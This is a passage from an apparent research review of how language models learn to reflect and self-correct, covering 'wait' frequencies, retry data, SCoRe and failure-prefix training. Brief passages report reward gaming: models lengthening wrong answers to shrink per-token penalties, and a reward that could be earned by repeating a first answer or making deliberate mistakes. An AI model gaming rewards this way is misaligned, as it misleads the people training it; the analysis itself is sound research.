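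These counts don't adjust for the length of the answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that correct answers to MATH questions averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero. An eightfold increase in length could by itself produce five to seven times as many reflective words. Length explains the rise of "wait" less well, because that word started near zero. But the timing leaves some doubt even about "wait", because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and answers suddenly became longer.

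### Reflection in base models

DeepSeek-V3-Base could also have picked up the habit before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek pretrained it on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding text written by models, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It also reports that the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a lot of worked reasoning.

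Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and several other base models. Nearly all the models already reflected on their work in some answers. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so reinforcement learning strengthened a habit the base model already had.

Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of reflective phrases because it produced too many false positives, so their study doesn't show how often the base model wrote it. They searched instead for expressions such as "recheck" and "think again", and cross-checked the matches with GPT-4o-mini. They counted a question as showing reflection if at least one of eight answers contained it. The phrases varied by model family. Llama models often wrote "think again", for example, while "verify again" was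 common in Qwen2.5 and absent from the DeepSeek models. The researchers suspect that differences in pretraining data explain the variation.

They also found that answers can grow longer for a reason unrelated to reflection. GRPO divides each answer's contribution to training by its length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, the penalty per token is about 0.0012 when the answer has 500 tokens, but only 0.0001 when it has 5,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty per token for a wrong answer by making it longer. In their experiments, wrong answers stopped getting longer when they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation. Longer answers during training are thus weak evidence that a model is learning to reflect.

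### Correcting errors during pretraining

To find out when the ability to reflect appears, researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints, or saved versions, of partly trained OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) uses six sets of questions covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge, with two kinds of test:

- In tests of *situational reflection*, the solution contained a planted error. The researchers usually had a stronger model introduce small mistakes into a correct solution, such as a faulty sum or inference, so that it led to a wrong answer.
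- In tests of *self-reflection*, the solution was the model's own wrong attempt. The researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of the same size had answered incorrectly.

In both cases, they added "Wait," after the flawed solution and let the checkpoint continue. Early in its pretraining, one small model continued with "we forgot the cow!" and gave a new answer.

The six question sets and 40 checkpoints make 240 combinations. The checkpoints overcame at least one planted error in 231 of these and at least one of their own errors in 154. These counts are weak evidence, since a combination needed only one success to count and some of the sets contain thousands of problems. A more informative result is that accuracy with planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining computation, with an average correlation of 0.76.

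For the models' own errors, the rate at which checkpoints explicitly acknowledged a mistake improved more consistently with computation than accuracy did. The average correlation with the logarithm of computation was 0.72 for acknowledging mistakes and 0.36 for accuracy. In a task where they had to give the input to a short program, the checkpoints began to point out their errors well before they could correct them.

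This order makes sense because a model can recognize a wrong solution from one inconsistency, but finding the right answer may take knowledge or skill it lacks. The choice of questions also contributed, because correct second attempts were bound to be rare on questions that every checkpoint of a given size had already failed once.

The added "Wait," was not essential. On grade-school maths problems with planted errors, later checkpoints recovered more often even without it, usually without mentioning the mistake. They recovered most often after "Wait, I made a mistake". Results with a plain "Wait," fell in between and closely fitted a weighted average:

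accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly acknowledge an error, B is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and A is the accuracy without added words, counting only recoveries that don't mention the error. If e were 40%, B 60% and A 20%, the model would solve 36% of the problems. Much of the benefit of "Wait," therefore seems to come from prompting the model to say something is wrong.

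However, all the solutions in these tests were wrong, so a checkpoint that always wrote "I made a mistake" would have acknowledged every error. The rising rate could reflect better error detection or just a growing tendency to write such phrases after "Wait,". Testing correct solutions as well would distinguish the two. The experiment also supplies the word "Wait", which a model would otherwise have to produce itself. According to Kou and colleagues, the finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and the chat models trained from it never do.

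### Following "wait" through training

Kou and colleagues investigated where models' use of the word "wait" comes from. They compared 120 released or fully trained models, mostly by counting how often each wrote "wait" per 1,000 tokens on MATH-500 problems. Where possible, they also measured the model each one started from. The table groups the models by how they were trained.

| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
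|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that uses the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

*Reasoning traces* are worked solutions, usually written by another reasoning model. For zero-RL, the researchers counted a model as using "wait" if the word appeared at least once every 20,000 tokens on average. The 18 runs started from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the runs.

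The clearest comparison is between models trained from Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, trained by zero-RL, solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on R1's reasoning traces, solved 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens. A model can therefore reach high accuracy on these problems with or without the word, and how often it writes the word corresponds to how it was trained.

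The exception is General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, but after zero-RL the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, more than a hundred times higher. Most of these uses introduced corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." After the same recipe was applied to a larger Qwen3 model, the rate was 0.04, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues' own zero-RL run on the smaller base model ended at 0.03, after briefly reaching 0.08.

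Reinforcement learning can still make a word this rare more common. If each training step used 512 answers of 850 tokens, "wait" would appear about once per step at the base model's original rate. Its spread could then depend on whether those few appearances happened to be in correct answers. Kou and colleagues suggest this base model already had a latent tendency to use the word. Qwen3's pretraining included a stage rich in reasoning and synthetic data, though it is unclear whether this data contained reasoning traces.

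The count of 17 out of 18 excludes runs that the researchers could not reproduce. They adopted this rule after some runs scored far below their published accuracy. Without it, the count would be 22 out of 23, so the rule hardly affects the conclusion.

### The stage at which the word appears

Researchers can trace when OLMo-3 started writing "wait" during training because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that leading open research on reinforcement learning had relied on models whose pretraining and mid-training data were undisclosed. With such models, it is hard to separate what they learned during reinforcement learning from what they had learned earlier.

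The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model generated "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of pretraining and 4.03 times after mid-training, whose data included reasoning traces. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.1% to 35.7% over the same stage, before reinforcement learning began.

Not every "wait" signals reflection. A panel of annotators judged 2 of 27 uses from the pretraining stage to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from mid-training. If these small samples are representative, reflective uses alone rose from about 0.003 to 2.2 per 1,000 tokens.

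Fine-tuning seems to pass on the particular words in the traces. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, trained on traces from a later version of R1, was the only trace-trained model that did not clearly adopt "wait". Per 1,000 tokens, it used "wait" only 0.2 times, "but" 98 times and "perhaps" 28 times.

This evidence suggests that the habit comes from training on text that contains revisions, but it is observational. Mid-training changed much more than the model's exposure to "wait", and we can't tell from the stage alone which examples were responsible. Experiments that train models on deliberate mistakes and corrections can test the cause more directly.

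### Recipes that multiply the word and one that erases it

Once a model uses "wait", reinforcement learning can make the word more or less common. In the released OLMo-3 zero-RL run, the rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0, then fell to 12.4 at the final checkpoint. In a similar run on MiMo-7B, another base model that already used the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62.

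The form of "wait" also changed. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5% in OLMo-3, as phrases like "Wait no" became more common. Repetitions such as "Wait, wait" nearly doubled as a share of all uses, and the average length of sentences beginning with the word fell from 11.8 words to 6.1. By the end, some of these sentences only restated values that were already correct, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1."

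Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe, which omitted the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. The rate of "Wait" fell to 0.81 times its original level, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. When reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the rate in OLMo-3 rose only from 3.9 to 4.5.

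In another experiment, the researchers taught the word "wait" to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model that didn't use it. They fine-tuned the model on 512 short, correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait,", and it then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%, and "wait" did not appear in a sample of more than 3 million tokens.

The length limit does not seem to explain the drop in the model's use of "wait". Almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had hit the limit and earned no reward, so training could have favoured shorter answers and removed the word as a side effect. But the rate still fell from 7.45 to below 0.01 when the researchers repeated the experiment with a much higher limit and counted only finished answers. A matching run that used "Next," in place of "Wait," reached similar final accuracy (66.6%, compared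 with 68.2%), so the model did not need "wait" to improve.

The model may have been able to lose the marker without harm because it opened sentences in correct solutions, where there were no errors to correct. In OLMo-3, by contrast, the word came with reasoning traces, where it often introduced a re-check. But the two cases also differ in model, size and amount of training data, and the OLMo-3 runs show that the training recipe matters even with the same base model. Kou and colleagues do not establish how much of the difference is due to each factor.

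### A more sensitive alarm with a lower threshold

A higher rate of "wait" could mean that the model detects more errors, or only that it produces the word more readily. In the alarm test with planted errors, d′ reflects how well the model detects errors, and c reflects how readily it produces "wait".

Before the released zero-RL run, OLMo-3's hit rate of 47.1% and false-alarm rate of 19.9% have z-scores of −0.07 and −0.84. Afterward, the rates of 73.7% and 25.4% have z-scores of 0.63 and −0.66. This gives:

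- Before: d′ = −0.07 − (−0.84) = 0.77, and c = −½(−0.07 − 0.84) ≈ 0.46.
- After: d′ = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29, and c = −½(0.63 − 0.66) ≈ 0.01.

The same formulas show what would have happened if only one of the two had changed:

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Only the criterion changes | 65% | 35% | 0.77 | 0.01 |
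| Only sensitivity changes | 57% | 13% | 1.29 | 0.46 |
| Both change, as measured | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

The model became both more prone to write "wait" and better at telling errors from correct steps. The first change alone would have raised false alarms to about 35%, and the second alone would have lowered them to about 13%. With both changes, the measured rate was 25.4%.

This counts against the idea that "wait" is purely a matter of style. Before reinforcement learning, a "wait" was 2.4 times as likely after an error as after a correct step, and this rose to 2.9 times afterward. Kou and colleagues had predicted, before their main experiments, that the word would instead lose its connection to errors as it became more common, much as words in human languages can lose meaning through frequent use.

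The base model had a d′ of 0.77 even though it had learned the word "wait" only by predicting text. If "wait" tends to follow mistakes in the training data, a model can predict the word better by detecting the mistakes. Learning to imitate the style of such text can therefore also teach a model to detect errors, or to express in words a signal it already computes. The second possibility fits the steering experiments in which a direction taken from a base model made a reasoning model backtrack.

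It is less certain what improved during reinforcement learning. OLMo-3's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 52% to 85% in the same run, so the model may have detected more of the planted errors because it got better at arithmetic. Or it may have detected them all along and become more likely to write "wait" when it did. Either change would produce the same test results. The test also uses only planted arithmetic errors, some of which a model could catch by comparing two numbers in the text.

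The result does not hold for every reasoning model. When Kou and colleagues counted any revision marker instead of only "wait", d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 in the zero-RL run but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, where reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning. The OLMo-3 model also became slightly less prone to write a marker, as its criterion rose from −0.20 to −0.05. A "wait" is therefore stronger evidence of an error in some models than in others, and anyone who monitors reasoning for such words would need to test each model separately.

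Their comparison of "Wait," and "Next," after correct steps doesn't settle whether the word itself causes revisions. A rule-based check for changed values found no difference, but only 5 of 50 changes it flagged were real, according to another model. A judge model found more revisions after "Wait," than after "Next,". The rates were 11.7% and 5.0% in the OLMo-3 base model, and 20.8% and 5.5% after reinforcement learning. However, this judge agreed poorly with human annotators on the same task.

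### Words, revisions and larger models

A model can revise its work without writing "wait". In Kou and colleagues' zero-RL runs on Qwen2.5-Math, almost all the sentences that opened with a possible revision marker began with "However", the word that introduced the correction of Eliza's overtime rate. The near-absence of "wait" shows only that zero-RL rarely introduces that word, so zero-RL may still teach revision.

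Revision itself is harder to measure. Some researchers ask another model to label it. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of zero-RL across many base models, uses GPT-4o to find backtracking, which it defines as identifying an error and explicitly revising an earlier method. Such judges can be misleading. Kou and colleagues had ten annotators agree on labels for 60 sentences that OLMo-3 wrote, some before its zero-RL run and some late in it, and compared these with two judge models' labels. The table shows the estimated share of sentences that contain a revision.

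| | Base model | Late in zero-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Judge: gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |

Revisions became much more common according to the humans and one judge, but half as common according to the other judge, because it mislabelled many ordinary base-model sentences as revisions. The human sample is small, and the 15.9% has a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0%, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Still, the sample suggests that this run increased actual revisions, not just use of the word.

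Kou and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are also limited by model size, since they come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained mainly on mathematics in English, while R1-Zero has 671 billion. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a model with a trillion parameters. They report that it began to verify its own work and to write in a more human-like tone, although they used no human-written reasoning examples. They divide the training into an early "discovery" phase, in which the model becomes able to solve new problems, and a longer "sharpening" phase, in which it solves them more reliably.

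Tang and colleagues' recipe may also favour rare words more than standard GRPO does. Standard GRPO ignores some tokens whose probabilities have changed too much since the model wrote the answer. Tang and colleagues kept every token to strengthen reasoning tokens that the base model seldom writes. In the first stage, they also gave longer correct answers more weight. A larger model, a different recipe or habits learned in pretraining could each explain the self-checking. As Kou and colleagues point out, the study does not report how often the base model already wrote the marker, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning introduced the marker or made it more frequent.

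## What happens when models are trained to correct themselves

Researchers have tested whether training can teach a model to revise by putting mistakes and corrections into its training data or by rewarding it for recovering from an error.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, asked why models that can find a mistake afterwards don't correct it immediately. One possible reason is that their training data contains few mistakes followed immediately by a correction, because people usually delete the errors they notice before publishing.

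### Mistakes in the pretraining data

Ye and colleagues had a program write both the problems and the solutions so that they could control the mistakes exactly. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in each of a school's film studios. The solutions calculate them one sentence at a time, as in "Define Film Studio's Messenger Backpack as W; so W = 13." The arithmetic is easy because it uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 22, so the hard part is getting the steps in the right order. The most common mistake is to name a quantity before working out the others it depends on.

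To make *retry data*, the program takes a correct solution and inserts false starts before some of its sentences. Each false start names a quantity that can't be computed yet. A special "back" token follows, and then the solution continues with a correct step. The back token deletes nothing, so the false start stays in the text, as it would in an ordinary revision.

The *retry rate* r is the chance of a false start before each sentence. After each false start, the program may add another with the same probability, so the average number of false starts per sentence is r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r). The average is 0.25 at a retry rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

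Ye and colleagues pretrained models on this data and tested them on problems longer than any in their training data. In the medium set, training problems had at most 15 operations and test problems had up to 23. In the hard set, the limits were 21 and 32. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose data contained more false starts trained on fewer problems.

| Retry rate | Medium set, 23 operations | Hard set, 32 operations |
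|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 77.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 87.2% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 91.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Models trained on many mistakes still made few of their own. At a retry rate of 0.2, they used the back token fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. In the training data, a correct step still follows 80% of the time and the false starts are spread over many different quantities, so a correct step remains the most likely continuation. Excluding the false starts from the training loss, so that the model never learned to write them, made little difference.

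It is less clear that the models improved by correcting themselves. Each back token also labels a quantity as not yet computable, which could teach a model to choose better on its first try. Retries averaged 0.3 per problem, which could account for a gain of 14 points but doesn't show that they caused it.

Ordinary worked solutions don't list the steps that would be wrong at each point. As an easy substitute, Ye and colleagues took a quantity from a later sentence and inserted it earlier as a false start. Some of these false starts are not mistakes, because the order of certain steps doesn't matter. At a retry rate of 0.2, training on them worked almost as well as training on real mistakes, with 91.0% accuracy on the longest medium problems. At 0.5, accuracy fell to 61.1%, well below that of the model trained without mistakes. A likely reason is that the back token then often follows a correct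 step, so the model learns to abandon sound reasoning.

### Adding the habit afterwards

Most developers start from a finished model and would prefer to teach it to correct itself by fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues tried this with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They took a model pretrained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned it on retry data with a rate of 0.2. The original model's accuracy on the longest medium problems was 77.7%. The larger LoRA settings were only slightly better, reaching about 79% at best, and the smallest lowered accuracy to 63.3%.

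Fine-tuning all the weights did work, raising accuracy to 88.3%, but it took as many tokens as the original pretraining. At least in this experiment, then, the failure was specific to fine-tuning that makes smaller changes to the weights. Ye and colleagues conjecture that a model has to revise its internal computation to recover from a mistake, and that this requires larger changes to the weights, but they did not examine those computations. Training a detector for the mistakes was much easier and required only a very small change to the model's input layer.

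Three other groups fine-tuned existing chat models on written corrections. McKenzie and colleagues used examples of answers that restart after an off-topic opening, and Yang and Jia used verdicts on factual answers. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used long solutions to maths problems and varied how many corrected a wrong answer along the way.

| Training examples | Effect on revision | Effect on success |
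|---|---|---|
| Restarts after off-topic text | Restarts became steadily more common as their share of the examples grew | The share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat |
| Verdicts on factual answers | Retraction of wrong birthplace answers rose from 25.8% to 84.5% | Precision fell from 90.1% to 78.2%; no right answer was required |
| Maths solutions, 0% to 100% with a corrected answer | Answers stayed about equally long | The chance of going from a wrong answer to a right one stayed at 5.0–5.9% in Llama and 3.6–4.6% in Qwen |

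McKenzie and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the restarts and trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the part after the off-topic opening. The flat success rate suggests that the model learned to restart but not to recover. However, they tested the model with steering on, which had also made recovery harder for Llama-3.3-70B. They never trained it under steering and tried only one recipe, so a different recipe might raise the success rate.

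Kang and colleagues chose about 6,000 problems for which the reasoning model Qwen3-8B had written both a solution that reached a wrong answer and later corrected it, and a solution that only confirmed an answer that was already right. They built five datasets from these same problems, using the corrected solution for 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them. After training two models on these datasets, they measured how often a wrong answer was followed by a right one within the same solution. In both models, this rate showed no upward trend as the share of corrected solutions grew, and overall accuracy varied by less than two points.

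A companion experiment suggests why text full of re-checks can still be useful. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after anywhere from one to six answers and kept the total amount of training text the same. Training on solutions with six answers instead of one raised accuracy by about 4 points, averaged over the two models. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points, and later changes for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that repeated checks show a model several ways to solve the same problem. A similar effect may explain part of the benefit of retry data.

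These results don't show that corrective examples are useless in general. The examples used Qwen3-8B's mistakes, and the models being trained may make different ones. The training set with no corrected answers also contained many re-checks, so the experiment compares two kinds of reflection and doesn't test training without reflection.

### When fine-tuning improves the verdict

Yang and Jia had more success with a simpler task. They added "is the correct answer" to the right answers in their training data and "is not the correct answer" to the wrong ones. The wrong answers came from the model itself, so the training covered mistakes it was likely to make again. After fine-tuning, Llama3.1-8B retracted 90.3% of its wrong answers to the parent questions, up from 14.8%.

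For the birthplace questions, the share of right answers that the model retracted, again calculated from precision and recall, rose from 2.8% to about 24%. The model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with its sensitivity (d′) increasing from 1.26 to 1.73. But its criterion (c) fell from 1.28 to −0.15, so most of the extra retractions come from a greater readiness to retract.

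Probes for the model's belief also suggest that its internal assessment of its answers became more accurate. The probes were not retrained, yet they separated right answers from wrong ones better after fine-tuning than before. The assessment still affected what the model wrote. When Yang and Jia used the original belief vector to steer the fine-tuned model toward disbelief, it rejected every answer. When they steered it toward belief, it retracted only 28.5% of the wrong birthplace answers.

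But the training made the task easier than it is in ordinary conversation, because the model learned to give a verdict after every answer and no longer had to stop and comment unprompted. It also never had to find the right answer, and the test questions were the same kinds as the training questions.

### Deciding to retry and retrying well

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), offers an explanation for why imitation so often teaches the words without the skill. The hypothesis divides self-correction into two jobs that a single model has to do. It produces an answer, and then it decides whether to stop or try again. Three probabilities describe the process:

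- p is the chance that an attempt is right.
- a is the chance that the model accepts a right answer.
- r is the chance that it rejects a wrong one.

An attempt ends the process with a right answer with probability p × a. The model goes on to another attempt with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r, either because it rejected a right answer or because it rejected a wrong one. Adding up all the possible rounds gives

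accuracy = pa / (1 − [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)r])

Suppose a model gets 20% of its attempts right and always accepts a right answer. If it never rejects a wrong answer, its accuracy stays at 20%. If it rejects half of its wrong answers and tries again each time, its accuracy rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.4), or 33%, even though each attempt is no more likely to be right. The formula applies when every new attempt has the same chance of success, so a model that keeps repeating its mistake would gain less.

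Zhao and colleagues argue that imitating worked corrections is a poor way to train a model's decision to backtrack. A correction may contain hundreds of tokens of calculation and only a few that express the decision, so copying it mostly teaches the calculation. Reinforcement learning instead applies one score for the whole answer equally to both. They derive this formally for a penalty that keeps a model close to a reference model, and treat fine-tuning as a similar case.

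The argument from length is not fully convincing, because reinforcement learning also adds up its updates over all the tokens in an answer, and most of those belong to the calculation. A simpler and possibly more important difference is that in reinforcement learning, the model tries out its own decisions and earns a higher reward on average for going back after a wrong answer than after a right one. A set of successful corrections lacks this contrast because every example goes back after a wrong answer.

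To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit numbers by five-digit numbers, using either fine-tuning on solutions with reflection or reinforcement learning. They then tested the trained models on multiplication problems of other sizes, with 100 problems for each size.

| Digits in the two numbers | 3 × 5 | 3 × 6 | 3 × 7 | 3 × 8 | 3 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
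| Fine-tuned on reflective solutions | 94% | 49% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 90% | 72% | 53% | 34% |

On the longer problems, the fine-tuned model almost never rejected a wrong answer, while the other model still rejected 40% to 60% of them. With the example's numbers, the formula gives an accuracy close to what the researchers observed on the longest problems. But the decision whether to reject an answer doesn't explain the whole gap, because the fine-tuned model's first answers also got worse more quickly.

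Kang and colleagues found a different pattern when they compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The training mostly improved the models' first answers, not their decisions about whether to change them. In the 7B model, first answers improved by 7.7 points, while the contribution of later changes grew by only 0.1. In the 32B model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already trained on long reasoning, and their tests, unlike the multiplication problems, didn't go far beyond their training. Better decisions about whether to change an answer may matter most when a model's first answers are often wrong and easy to check.

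The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why imitation worked in some cases. Ye and colleagues' models learned from retry data through next-token prediction alone, and Yang and Jia's model became better at judging its answers through ordinary fine-tuning. In both cases, the training text marked errors unusually clearly. The back token always followed a real mistake, except in the experiments with fake ones, and the verdicts directly labeled answers as right or wrong. Long reasoning traces are much less informative, since most of their re-checks follow answers that need no correction. Imitation may therefore teach models when to correct themselves if the examples tie that decision closely to errors, though nobody has directly compared such examples with ordinary reasoning traces in the same model.

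### Rewarding improvement between attempts

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is an influential attempt to train self-correction with rewards. A Gemini model answers a problem, then receives a second prompt stating that there might be an error and asking for a corrected solution. This is not mid-generation revision, because the correction is requested, but the study shows how both imitation and simple rewards can go wrong.

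Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of MATH problems on its first attempt and only 41.4% on its second. Fine-tuning on its own successful corrections made this drop slightly larger, because the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both attempts were right made the second attempt 0.4 points more accurate than the first. Fine-tuning on wrong solutions paired with right ones produced a gain of 1.8 points, but adding pairs of right solutions to that set removed the gain, because the model no longer turned any wrong answer into a right one.

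Part of the problem was that the training examples contained old mistakes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training on fresh attempts, but simply rewarding the second answer also failed. The model can earn that reward by improving its first answer and repeating it, which works as well on the training problems as learning to correct.

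The method that Kumar and colleagues developed, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for a right second answer, while a strong penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It therefore can't succeed just by improving the first answer. In the second stage, both answers earn a reward, with a bonus for progress:

reward = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, for example, the reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. When α is greater than 1, correcting a wrong first answer earns more than being right twice, so in principle the bonus could encourage deliberate mistakes. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where accuracy on the first attempt rose to 60.0%.

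After training with SCoRe, the model's second attempt reached 64.4%, which was 4.4 points higher than its first. The original model's score had dropped 11.2 points between attempts. Nearly all of the improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 1.4% of problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe increased corrections more on the programming problems of HumanEval, where the share rose from 7.9% to 15.2% for Gemini 1.0 Pro.

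Both stages contributed to the gain between attempts on MATH, which fell from 4.4 points to 2.2 without the first stage and to 2.6 without the bonus. When the researchers trained the model on single attempts only, its second attempts scored 2.4 points lower than its first.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

When a model is trained to correct itself within a single answer, the results of reinforcement learning can also depend on how the model behaved before training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. With the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked more often than Llama did.

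The researchers then *primed* Llama by briefly fine-tuning it on solutions that showed habits such as backtracking and verification. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched or exceeded Qwen. Solutions that showed these habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones, so the model was probably not just learning how to solve the puzzles. Filling the examples with meaningless text of the same length did not help.

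This suggests that models can learn the habit of correcting themselves by imitation, and that reward then strengthens the habit where it helps. It also fits the finding that reinforcement learning rarely gets a model to write "wait" if it never did so before. However, trying one combination after another is a natural way to solve Countdown, and priming may matter less for tasks that don't involve search.

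### Starting from a failed solution

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged but has the model continue from a partly written wrong answer. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, applied this to problems that a model almost always solves. A model learns little from such problems under GRPO. If it is right 95% of the time, about 44% of its groups of 16 answers will contain no wrong answer, so every advantage in those groups is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

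Kim and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to generate 128 solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. The model was wrong between one and seven times on 2,147 problems. For each of these problems, they took one wrong solution, cut it at different points, and kept the opening from which the model recovered about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from these openings, rewarding it for reaching the right answer.

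Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. Cutting every wrong solution in the middle, without measuring the chance of recovery, reached 44.3%.

The researchers tested whether the model had learned to recover by giving it the first 30% of other solutions, some wrong and some right. They used 131 problems that every model compared sometimes solved and sometimes failed.

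| | No opening | After a wrong opening | After a right opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on failed openings | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |

The trained model recovers from wrong openings more often but benefits less from right ones. The gap between its accuracy after right and wrong openings shrinks from 32 points to about 19. The model seems to rely less on the opening, whether right or wrong. This looks more like a greater tendency to abandon any line of reasoning than a better ability to recognise errors, but accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues studied only one small model, on mathematics.

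In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tried a similar method with planted errors. GPT-4o-mini wrote a single flawed step for each problem, and Qwen3-4B had to continue from it. After reinforcement learning on a mixture of clean and flawed openings, the model solved 24 of 100 test problems with a planted error, compared with 19 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 20 before any reinforcement learning. Each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. On clean problems, both trained models scored 41%. The prompt also told the model to correct any errors it noticed, so this is a weaker test of unprompted revision.

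### Deleting the mistake

In all these experiments, the mistake stays in the text, but Ye and colleagues also tried removing it. They took a model trained only on correct solutions and added a detector that checked each sentence as the model wrote it. Whenever the detector found a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and had the model write another, up to ten times per solution.

The detector was right 99% of the time across all the possible next steps, yet accuracy on the longest medium problems rose only from 78% to 80%. A detector with perfect knowledge of the right steps helped much more. The 99% figure makes the detector look better than it is because it includes many easy cases. An earlier probe of the same kind detected only about 60% of the model's mistakes.

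When the program deletes a sentence, it also removes the model's record of what failed, so the model may write the same thing again. Under greedy decoding it would, so the method has to rely on random sampling to produce something different. A model trained on retry data can still attend to the false start when it chooses the next step, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

Other methods train the model to trigger the deletion itself, mainly to stop harmful text. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems in which the model writes a special reset token and starts its whole answer again. This wastes good text when the problem comes late. For example, if the last 20 tokens of a 1,000-token answer are harmful, a reset also deletes the 980 good tokens before them.

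One method lets the model name the kind of violation and then write a command to go back a chosen number of tokens. The software displaying the answer removes that many tokens and continues with whatever the model writes next. The removed text and the command stay in the model's context, so for the model this is an ordinary revision written in a special notation.

The model first learns the command from safe answers into which the researchers inserted a harmful passage. Reinforcement learning then uses the judgments of another model:

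| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without going back | +1 |
| Leaves harmful text in place | −1 |
| Goes back when nothing was wrong | −0.5 |
| Removes harmful text and continues well | +1 |
| Removes harmful text but continues badly | −0.2 |

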